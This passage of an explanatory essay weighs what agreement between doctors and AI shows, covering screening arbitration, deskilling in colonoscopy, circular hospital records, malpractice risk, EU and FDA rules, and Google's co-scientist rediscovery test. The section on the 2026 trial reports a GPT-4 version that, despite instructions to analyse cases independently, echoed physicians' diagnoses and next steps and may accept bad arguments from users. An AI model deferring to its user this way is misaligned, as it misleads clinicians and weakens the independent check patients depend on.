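Pozzi and colleagues also oppose a standard protocol for all disagreements. That leaves more to the doctor's judgement, which is uncomfortable because clinicians in the ear study were right only 32% of the time after rejecting the AI's answer. A hospital would also find it hard to learn from its mistakes if every doctor handled disagreements differently.

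Like Jongsma and Sand before them, they warn that a doctor and an AI can agree for different reasons and both be wrong, though they don't propose a way to catch this. Their question about evidence can help here too. If a doctor has examined the patient and the AI has read only the scan, their agreement draws on more information than agreement between two readers of the same scan. A doctor can ask what information the AI was given even when nobody can explain how it reached its answer.

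### Arbitration in breast screening

Kempt and Nagel model their rule on breast screening in Germany, where two physicians read each mammogram. The physicians' opinions need further discussion, called arbitration, only if they conflict.

Suppose two readers examine mammograms from 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. Each reader detects 80% of the cancers and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy women, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

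| Readers' answers | Women | Women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 304 | 43 |
| They disagree | 482 | 10 |
| Both clear | 9,214 | 7 |

Arbitrators who review the 482 disagreements will find a cancer in about one of every 50. If they also reviewed the mammograms that both readers had cleared, they would look at about 1,300 for every cancer among them, and would miss some of those cancers. Letting agreement settle the cleared cases is reasonable, although seven women with cancer will wrongly believe they are healthy.

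Agreement doesn't settle the diagnosis when both readers flag a woman. She still has further imaging and perhaps a biopsy, which are needed because only 43 of the 304 women both readers flag have cancer. Kempt and Nagel therefore draw more from the screening model than it supports. They would let an AI's agreement settle positive diagnoses as well, including ones that lead straight to treatment.

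If an AI replaces one of the readers, the amount of arbitration depends on how often it makes the same errors as the radiologist. With the same accuracy but fully independent errors, disagreements would double to about 960, and only two cancers, instead of seven, would be missed by both readers. So a hospital that chooses an AI because it rarely disagrees with the radiologists will save money on arbitration but may miss more cancers.

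### Who should answer first

Rosenbacke and colleagues advise doctors to reach their own decision before consulting an AI. Doing so makes agreement more informative but doesn't prevent false confirmation. The dermatologists in the 2020 survey had all committed to an answer first, and they became more confident in their mistakes when the AI made the same ones.

The AI also has to answer without knowing the doctor's opinion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested AI-first and physician-first orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis of a written case before answering. The other group recorded an answer first, then gave it to the AI together with the case. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently before comparing the two opinions.

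| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from about two points in favour of seeing the AI's analysis second to eight in favour of seeing it first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher, a statistically significant difference. Having doctors answer before they see the AI's analysis may therefore make agreement better evidence but the final answer slightly worse, at least when the AI is more accurate than the doctor.

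The physicians who scored 75% without AI were the same ones who scored 82% after consulting it, so their improvement may have come partly from the chance to reconsider their answers, whether or not the AI's advice was useful. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. Nearly all the physicians in both groups said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses.

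When the AI went second, the physician's answer influenced its analysis, even though its instructions were to disregard that answer. It repeated more of the physician's diagnoses than when it went first, and it recommended all of the physician's next steps in 52% of sampled cases, compared with 24%. A safer design would hide the physician's and the AI's answers from each other until both had finished, and the software could still compare them afterwards.

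The trial also bears on Kempt and Nagel's claim that an AI can't exchange reasons. In one case, the AI described a patient as having a fever, and a physician pointed out that the patient's temperature was only 99.6°F (37.6°C). The AI accepted the correction and explained why it mattered. Language models can therefore discuss a diagnosis in a way that the image-reading software of 2021 could not. But a model that tends to agree with its user may accept a bad argument as readily as a good one, so persuading it is weak evidence that the doctor is right.

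### A warning that comes from other AIs

Some researchers have tried to make doctors more careful as they read an AI's advice. In a 2026 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians with training in AI six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in their earlier trial, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. This time both groups saw the flawed advice, and one group also received a nudge, a prompt meant to influence a decision without restricting it.

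The nudge consisted of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, marked with a coloured traffic light. Physicians who received it scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those was about 15 points. The trial can't show which part of the nudge helped, or whether physicians with the nudge did better than they would have without AI.

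The traffic light's rating was the average of ratings from three language models made by different developers. This is a sensible way to catch errors that the researchers planted, because the models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. An error that ChatGPT makes by itself may be harder to catch, since models from different companies often share errors and all three might give it a good rating.

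The nudge would then be least useful against false confirmation. If a case misleads the doctor, ChatGPT and the three models in the same way, the doctor will see a green light beside a diagnosis that already seemed right. To test this, researchers would need to use the AI's natural errors and count how often the light was green when the doctor had independently made the same mistake.

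## What are the longer-term safety risks of relying on agreement with AI?

Experiments on doctors and AI usually last a few hours or weeks, so they can't show how years of use might change doctors' skills or hospitals' records. If doctors lose the ability to diagnose unaided, or the records fill up with the AI's own answers, the AI's mistakes become harder to catch. Researchers have directly tested whether doctors lose skill, with conflicting results. The concern about records still rests mostly on argument, although experiments support the first step of that argument.

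### Colonoscopy on days without the AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

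*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that adopted an AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

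In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months after, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without AI (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. When the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still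 31% lower after the centres introduced AI. But they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

The colonoscopies done with the AI switched on give some reason to suspect that the mix of patients had changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% they found before they had the AI. In a randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have brought the rate in these centres to about 34% if neither the patients nor the doctors had changed. Either there were fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors had become less careful even with the AI's help, or the AI was less useful in these centres than in the trial.

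Detection rates fell in all four centres, and fell most in the two where they started highest. Regression to the mean could explain why the rates fell further in those two. It explains the overall fall less well, because the researchers did not select the centres for their high rates.

The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. The doctors may therefore have missed mainly less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could not rule out a large change in either direction.

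### A Norwegian trial with no clear change

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

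The less experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after they stopped using it. For the experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, six of them experienced |
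| Unaided colonoscopies, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |
| When the later unaided colonoscopies took place | On days without AI, while the doctors still used it on other days | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm, measured by eye |
| Change in the odds of a find | 31% lower | 5% lower |
| 95% confidence interval | 47% lower to 11% lower | 18% lower to 11% higher |

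The difference in timing may explain much of the disagreement. A doctor who uses AI on most days may pay less attention on a day without it, but recover soon after giving up AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary in this way. If so, the Polish doctors lost some of their concentration but not their ability, though a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case.

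The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention, and so had little chance to become dependent on it. The trial also did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so if doctors mainly lose the ability to spot polyps that small, the trial would not have detected the change.

Other changes could have hidden a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors. They had nearly two years of practice by the last phase and should have improved with or without AI. Their patients in that phase were also older and less often had inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences were associated with finding more polyps in this trial. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

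The two results are closer than the labels "deskilling" and "no deskilling" suggest. For the six experienced Norwegian doctors alone, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a growth to 12% higher odds. A fall of between 11% and 24% is compatible with both studies, although they counted different kinds of growth. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a Japanese study in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, but they note that doctors may have gained skill in that time for other reasons.

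Sánchez concludes from the wider evidence that nobody has established how large or lasting such effects are. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established way to prevent deskilling. Neither study shows what happens to doctors who learn with AI from their first patient, since even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had already done 100 colonoscopies.

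If deskilling occurs, it could make an AI look better than it is. Suppose an AI misses 20 of 100 cancers, and doctors who read the same scans unaided find 10 of those 20. A hospital that checks the AI against its doctors will count 10 misses. If the doctors' ability then falls by a fifth, about as much as the detection rate did in Poland, they will find only eight. The hospital will then count eight misses, and the AI will appear to have improved even though it still misses 20.

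Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials elsewhere may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors who also use the AI may do worse in the unaided group. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with the AI and 22.4% without it over the same months, so the AI seems to add about three percentage points. However, they had found adenomas in 28.4% before the AI arrived, and compared with that figure it adds nothing. The suspicion is reasonable, but it depends on the fall in unaided detection in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%, being real.

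### How an AI's answers become its own labels

An AI can also affect the standard people judge it by when its answers enter the hospital's records. A radiologist reads a scan with the AI's answer on the screen and sometimes adopts it, and the hospital files the radiologist's report as the diagnosis. Later, the hospital uses its filed diagnoses to check whether the AI still works, or the developer uses them to train a new version. Either way, they compare the AI with answers it helped produce.

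Suppose an AI and a group of radiologists, working separately, each read 850 of the same 1,000 scans correctly. Both are right on 770 scans, and both make the same mistake on 70. Only the AI is right on another 80, and only the radiologists are right on the remaining 80. They agree on 840 scans, or 84%.

Now the radiologists see the AI's answers before they report. They can't tell in which of the 160 disagreements the AI is right, so they adopt its answer at the same rate whether it is right or wrong.

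| Share of disagreements in which radiologists adopt the AI's answer | Agreement between the AI and the filed diagnoses | AI mistakes that the records show, out of 150 | Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of the filed diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 80 | 85% | 85% |
| Half | 92% | 40 | 85% | 85% |
| Three-quarters | 96% | 20 | 85% | 85% |

Agreement rises from 84% to 96% and three-quarters of the AI's visible mistakes disappear from the records, but the number of patients with the right diagnosis does not increase. A hospital manager who saw only the second column would think the AI was improving.

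The records can also understate a decline in the AI's accuracy. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the AI starts to misread 100 more scans that the radiologists would have read correctly unaided. Its accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, and its agreement with unaided readings would fall from 84% to 74%. But if the radiologists still adopt its answer in three-quarters of disagreements, the recorded agreement falls only from 96% to 93.5%, which a hospital could easily overlook. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the diagnoses that patients receive falls from 85% to 77.5%.

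Training a new version on the filed diagnoses can make the problem permanent. In the last row of the table, 130 of the old AI's 150 mistakes are recorded as correct answers. A new version that reproduced those records perfectly would score 100% against them and still be wrong on 150 scans. In practice a model can't learn every stray error, but it can learn errors that follow a pattern, such as calling a certain kind of scar a tumour. When radiologists adopt the new version's answers, those errors go into the next set of records.

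The first step of this process has experimental support. In the Madrid consultations, showing doctors the AI's suggestions raised agreement much more than it raised accuracy. The later steps are inferred from arithmetic. How much they matter in a real hospital depends on how often doctors defer to the AI and how often a biopsy or later follow-up corrects a diagnosis.

At least one case suggests that hospitals can use a weak AI for some time without noticing. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in clinical use when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it ranked the first as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Routine use had not exposed the problem. Sánchez does not attribute this to circular labels, but a hospital that relied on such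 labels would find this kind of problem even harder to detect.

A hospital can avoid this circularity by hiding the AI's answers from radiologists for a random sample of scans, as the researchers did in Madrid. In the scanner example, disagreements across 500 such readings would rise from about 80 to about 130, too large a change to attribute to chance. But this works only while the radiologists can still read scans well without the AI.

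### Why it may be safer to be wrong together

Doctors may also agree with an AI because they fear being sued if they overrule it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University tested how the public would judge such cases in an experiment described in the university's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

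According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9% of jurors held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the AI had found, but only 50.0% did so when the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. On these results, a radiologist who makes the same mistake as the AI is better off in court than one who makes it alone. When jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed the AI had found fell from 72.9% to 48.8%.

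The team's next experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the way a radiologist works affects that risk. It appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, according to Penn State, where one of the researchers works. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner, suffered irreversible brain damage and sued.

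In both versions of the story, the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury. In the first version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's answer. In the second, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with it. Of the participants who read the first version, 106 of 142 (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) who read the second. The difference of 22 points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33) is unlikely to be due to chance.

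The experiment can't show why the second radiologist seemed less to blame. Jurors may have given credit for the independent first reading, or just for looking twice. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, cautions that the study can't predict what happens in real court trials, and that nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too.

Both experiments measured jurors' opinions, not doctors' behaviour. Fear of a lawsuit could plausibly make radiologists accept alarms they doubt, and two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said it would. But these studies did not measure how often this happens. If it is common, some of the agreement between doctors and AI reflects doctors' fear of being sued rather than their reading of the scan.

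Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer also makes agreement better evidence, so it may serve both the doctor's legal interest and the patient's medical interest. It would no longer serve both if radiologists rushed the first reading just to have it on file.

### What the law expects of human overseers

European law names automation bias as a risk. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output.

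Awareness may not be enough, because flawed advice lowered physicians' scores in the 2025 Pakistani trial despite their training in AI. Article 14 does not limit how often overseers may follow wrong advice, or require anyone to measure how often they do. When AI identifies people by their faces or other bodily features, the article generally requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, but it does not require this for diagnoses.

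*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law puts too much responsibility on developers and so neglects the setting in which people use AI. A hospital that gives a radiologist only a few seconds per scan can undermine a well-designed system, and the developer can do little about it.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028 as the date they start to apply to high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. High-risk systems in other areas, such as employment and education, must comply from 2 December 2027.

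Article 14 may never apply to medical devices in its present form. The European Commission can now limit the AI Act's requirements where another law already contains equivalent ones, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A separate proposal would move medical devices to a part of the Act with a regime that the law firm Osborne Clarke calls "light-touch". On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements for medical AI, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants rules for health institutions on human supervision of high-risk devices, which would address part of the complaint about developers.

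The US FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support explains which advisory software the agency does not regulate as a medical device. To be exempt under a 2016 law, software must, among other conditions, let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify.

The FDA therefore expects clinicians to check the software's reasons and reach their own judgement, but they may not have the time or knowledge to check them. In the experiment on skin disease, written explanations misled members of the public, although the results for physicians were less clear.

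### Evidence of harm to patients

There is little direct evidence that these longer-term risks have harmed patients. The Polish researchers measured how often doctors found adenomas, not how many patients later developed cancer. Doctors found cancer in six of the 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in eight of the 648 done without it afterwards, so there is no sign that they missed more cancers. The patient in the juror experiment was invented. The mistaken computer readings of heart tracings did lead to unnecessary drug treatment in ordinary practice, but they came from an older kind of automation.

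Incident reports are unlikely to fill this gap, because someone has to notice a mistake before they can report it. The hospital may have a record if a doctor and an AI disagree, but if both call a scan normal and the patient turns out to have cancer a year later, the case looks like any other missed diagnosis. Unless the hospital has saved what the AI displayed, investigators can't tell whether the AI influenced the doctor. A lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that patients are safe.

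Missed diagnoses were also common before AI. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 5.1% of adult outpatients in the United States, or 12 million people a year, receive a wrong or late diagnosis. If reliance on AI raised that rate to 5.3%, about half a million more people a year would be affected. A hospital would need to establish the true diagnosis of about 190,000 patients before adopting the AI, and another 190,000 afterwards, to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

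## What does it show when an AI reaches a hypothesis that scientists had already reached?

A hospital can often learn within a year or two whether a diagnosis was right, but *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) points out that a scientific hypothesis can take decades to confirm. A rediscovery test is a quicker way to judge an AI that proposes hypotheses. Scientists ask the AI a question they have already answered in unpublished experiments, and see whether it reaches the same answer.

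In the best-known test of this kind, José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched a result that Penadés's team had spent years establishing. The match is some evidence that the system can find a good hypothesis by combining published work, although earlier papers contained most of the ideas behind this one. The match adds hardly any evidence that the hypothesis is true, because the team's experiments had already shown that it was.

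### Capsids that borrow tails

A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. Its head, or capsid, holds its DNA, and its tail attaches to a bacterium so that the DNA can enter. A tail usually fits only one species of bacteria, or even one strain, so most phages infect a narrow range of hosts.

Some stretches of bacterial DNA spread by exploiting phages. When a phage becomes active in the cell, the stretch copies itself, and the copies travel to other bacteria in particles built with the phage's proteins. Penadés's team studies a family of these stretches called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), which make their own capsids but have no genes for tails. The team had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in different kinds of bacteria, including one found in seven species, and could not explain how they got there.

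He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) report in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* that bacteria release tailless cf-PICI capsids containing DNA. Outside the cell, these capsids pick up loose tails, which phages produce in excess, and the type of tail determines which species receives the DNA. To test this, the researchers mixed tailless capsids from *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with fluid from *Escherichia coli* that contained phage tails but no phage capsids. The capsids and tails joined into particles that could infect other species.

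In *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Penadés and Costa, Penadés explains why this took so long. Like other phage biologists, he assumed that only complete particles leave a cell. When a strain produced plenty of packaged DNA but none of it reached other bacteria, the team blamed the receiving bacteria and tried different ones. Then a student deleted the phages in an *E. coli* strain one at a time. Removing one stopped the transfer, but the cf-PICI still copied itself. The team realised that one phage could activate the cf-PICI while another supplied the tail, and the remaining experiments went quickly.

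### What the team asked and what the AI proposed

Costa had first asked the co-scientist how bacteria begin to pass DNA directly to one another, a question nobody has answered in 70 years. It returned five hypotheses that would have taken months to test. Penadés was impressed by them and saw that the cf-PICI question would allow a faster check, because his team already knew the answer.

The team gave the system a short prompt asking how cf-PICIs could spread across species, along with some background but none of the unpublished data. According to New Scientist, the background included a paper on cf-PICIs that the team had published in 2023. The system answered in two days.

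The co-scientist is a group of AI agents, built at the time on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), some agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, and others criticise them. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs, partly through simulated debates. Each win or loss changes a hypothesis's Elo rating, a type of score used in chess that rises more after beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Another agent combines and rewrites the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the same comparisons.

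A high rating means that the system's own agents preferred a hypothesis. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) reports that higher-rated answers were more often correct on a benchmark of difficult science questions. That is some reason to take the ratings seriously, though answers to settled questions are easier to judge than answers to open ones.

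The system gave the team five hypotheses. The one that matched the team's own was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of various phages and so reach more hosts. The system also advised the team to study two proteins that join the capsid to the tail, which the team already knew to be important. Another hypothesis was that cf-PICIs spread by conjugation, in which one bacterium passes DNA directly to another. Neither scientist had considered this, and they have started to test it. The system also suggested that the capsids might attach to bacteria without any tail, which the team's experiments ruled out. Penadés thought some of the proposals were reasonable but too general, because they would apply equally to related elements.

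The system's hypothesis matched only the outline of the team's discovery. It did not propose that capsids leave the cell without tails and find tails outside it, which was the main new idea in the team's paper. When the team asked a follow-up question about how the particles would form, Penadés says, the reply was "crap". The system therefore identified which phage parts cf-PICIs use to reach new species, but not how they use them.

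### Most of the answer was already in print

The title of the team's 2023 paper contains much of the answer: *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023). The paper showed that cf-PICIs build their own capsids and need only tails from phages. Biologists had also known for decades that the tail determines the host, and that capsids from one culture can join tails from another in a test tube. From these findings, it is a short step to suggest that cf-PICIs reach many hosts by taking many kinds of tail.

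Penadés agreed in the interview, saying that "everything was there" and that the system had connected the dots more than it had thought of something completely new. The system listed about 15 papers in support of the tail hypothesis. Most of the answer was therefore available to it, which counts as data leakage even if it had no access to the unpublished manuscript.

The popular comparison between ten years of human work and two days of AI work is therefore misleading. The team spent much of that decade establishing facts that the system could later read. A co-scientist in 2015 would not have had the 2023 paper, and without it might not have proposed tails.

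But combining scattered findings can be useful whether or not the result counts as original. The people who wrote the 2023 paper knew the subject as well as anyone, and they did not at first see the step from their paper to the answer, though it looks short now. Costa guesses that with such a hint at the start, half of their experiments might have failed instead of 90%, which would have saved six months to a year.

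Penadés credits the system's success to its lack of bias, because it did not start from his assumption about complete particles. The team thought cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages in the same cell, and according to New Scientist, the system may simply have overlooked this apparent limit. Ignoring the assumption helped here because it was wrong, but many assumptions in biology are right.

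A second rediscovery test also counts against the idea that the system is unbiased. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange. Penadés's team asked why plasmids seldom carry the short sequences that would let phages package them and spread them widely. The team's unpublished answer is that moving too much would harm the plasmids. Most of the system's hypotheses started from the same bias as the literature, most of which treats plasmids as selfish elements that spread as much as they can. Penadés found these hypotheses clever but wrong.

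### How much a match should count

A match is evidence of a system's ability only to the extent that it would have been unlikely without that ability. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the chance of a match if the system has the ability by the chance of a match if it doesn't. A match multiplies the odds that the system has the ability by this ratio, just as a doctor's positive reading multiplied the odds in the clinic example.

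Suppose we think there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that an AI is good at generating hypotheses. A good system would rank the right answer first half the time. A poor one would pick at random from 50 plausible answers, so it would have a 2% chance of a match. The likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.02 = 25, so a match raises the odds to 25 to 4, or a probability of 86%.

The other rows of the table each change one thing about this test.

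| Test | Chance of a match, good system | Chance of a match, poor system | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the system is good, after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guess, 50 plausible answers | 50% | 2% | 25 | 86% |
| The question leaves only five plausible answers | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| Five guesses allowed | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| 10% chance that the answer leaked | 55% | 12% | 4.7 | 54% |
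| Ten tests run, only a success reported | 99.9% | 18% | 5.5 | 58% |

In the leakage row, any system that has seen the answer repeats it, so a poor system matches 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.8% of the time. Even a 10% chance of leakage makes a match much weaker evidence that a system is good, because a poor system is much more likely to have seen the answer than to have guessed it.

These problems are worse in combination. If the question leaves five plausible answers and the system may give five, any system can match the scientists' hypothesis by listing them all, so a match shows nothing.

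### Applying the ratio to the co-scientist

Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his unpublished work, and Google said it did not, according to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*. Costa says the team had kept the work secret because it planned to patent the discovery.

The gaps in the system's answer are perhaps better evidence against a leak than these assurances. If it had read the manuscript, it would probably have mentioned the tailless capsids, and it would not have given a useless reply when the team asked how the particles form. Direct leakage therefore seems unlikely, and the match owes more to the 2023 paper than to any secret source.

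The worry that the question narrowed the answers is harder to dismiss. The people who wrote the question knew the answer, and they could have unintentionally steered the system through the background they chose to include. Penadés also called this a perfect problem for the test, because the facts were available and only needed connecting. Success on a question that suits the system so well may be weak evidence of how it would do on others.

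However, the team gave the same input to other AI models, including versions of Gemini and ChatGPT, and none gave the right answer. One suggested that cf-PICIs might use a single kind of tail that works on several species, which is close but wrong. After the team posted its findings online, at least one model found them and still answered incorrectly. So the answer was not obvious from the input to every competent model, and a model with access to an answer may still fail to use it.

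This comparison is the best evidence in the system's favour, but a few other models' failures can't show that the question was hard. If five models each had a 20% chance of finding the answer, all five would still miss it about a third of the time.

The number of guesses matters less if the system ranked the matching hypothesis first. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues say it did, but in the interview Costa called it only "one of the top" hypotheses. If we count a match anywhere among the system's five hypotheses, the likelihood ratio in the example falls from 25 to 8.

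Selective reporting is a concern here. Google's announcement described the cf-PICI success, while Penadés mentioned the plasmid failure near the end of an hour-long podcast. In the example, a good system fails half the time and a poor one 98% of the time, so one failure multiplies the ratio by 0.50 / 0.98, or about a half. The success and the failure together give a ratio of about 13, which still favours a good system but lowers the chance that the system is good from 86% to 76%. But if the team had run ten tests and nine had failed, those results would be about 17 times more likely from a poor system than from a good one.

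A figure caption in the peer-reviewed paper *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) states that laboratory experiments "subsequently verified" all the system's hypotheses. This presumably refers to the main hypothesis in each of the study's three projects, which included a search for leukaemia drugs. In the cf-PICI project, however, the experiments came before the AI's answer, and they contradicted one of its four other hypotheses.

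Penadés and Costa say they received no money from Google. But they co-wrote both papers about the test with Google's researchers, so nobody independent has judged whether the answers matched.

### Whether the hypothesis is true

The claim that the co-scientist can generate good hypotheses is separate from the claim that cf-PICIs spread by borrowing tails. People who read news reports of the match can easily think that the AI confirmed the discovery.

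Suppose the experiments had made the tail hypothesis 99% likely to be true, and that the AI would rank it first 30% of the time if it is true and 15% of the time if it is false, since the published papers point towards it either way. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so the match raises the probability from 99% to 99.5%, which would change few scientists' minds.

The ratio is low because the AI made no new observation. It worked from papers by Penadés's team and others, so its answer came partly from the team's own earlier work. Penadés and his colleagues, by contrast, examined tailless capsids under an electron microscope and showed that the capsids could pick up tails from another species' phages.

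The plasmid test suggests that the team saw it this way too. When the AI's answers contradicted the team's, Penadés concluded that the AI was wrong and started explaining what it had overlooked. He reported no new doubts about his own result. A match should not have raised the team's confidence much if a mismatch would not have lowered it.

The same match could have been more useful before the experiments. If the team had given the tail hypothesis a 10% chance, a likelihood ratio of 2 would have raised it to 18%. That is far from proof, but it might have led the team to test the idea sooner, and Penadés says this one was easy to test. An AI's hypothesis is most useful before anyone has done the work that would settle it, and a rediscovery test is impossible at that stage.

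### What a sound rediscovery test needs

Laboratories can't reuse the cf-PICI question to test newer models. The findings have been public since February 2025, so a newer model may have learned them in training or may find them by searching the web. A new test needs another unpublished result, or a system that has seen nothing written after a certain date.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested an ambitious version of the second approach, which is to train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Luck could hardly explain a success, because the number of possible equations is enormous. It would also be easy to tell whether the AI had succeeded, whereas the scientists in the cf-PICI test had to decide how much of the mechanism an answer must include.

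The cut-off would have to apply to everything the AI can read. A scan of an 1890 textbook may include a preface from 1960, and a single page about curved space could spoil the test. The prompt could also give away too much. Physicists now know that the answer lies in the geometry of space and time, so mentioning geometry would remove much of the difficulty.

Even with a perfect cut-off, the training data would include some of the ideas behind general relativity. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had developed the geometry he later used. An AI that got from there to general relativity would have done something extraordinary, but like the co-scientist, it would have started from work that brought the answer closer.

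A failure would be hard to interpret because the AI might have had too little to learn from. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model. A success could also be hard to interpret, because the developers would know the answer they were hoping for. If they kept adjusting the training until the AI succeeded, a success on the 50th attempt would mean much less than a success on the first.

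General relativity is also a single case, and a system's record on many ordinary questions would show more about its usefulness. Suppose a system matches the scientists' answers on three of 20 questions. If a poor system had a 2% chance of matching each answer, it would match at least three less than 1% of the time. If the chance were 20%, it would do so about 79% of the time. Testers therefore have to measure how easy the questions are, for example by giving the same material to other models and to scientists from neighbouring fields who don't know the results.

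Testers should also decide how many guesses to allow and what counts as a match before they see any answers, and they should publish every result. Someone who does not know the answer should write the prompt from the published literature, since the scientist who made the discovery almost certainly knows which papers matter. A separate judge could then compare the answers with the unpublished result without knowing whether each answer came from the AI, another model or a person.

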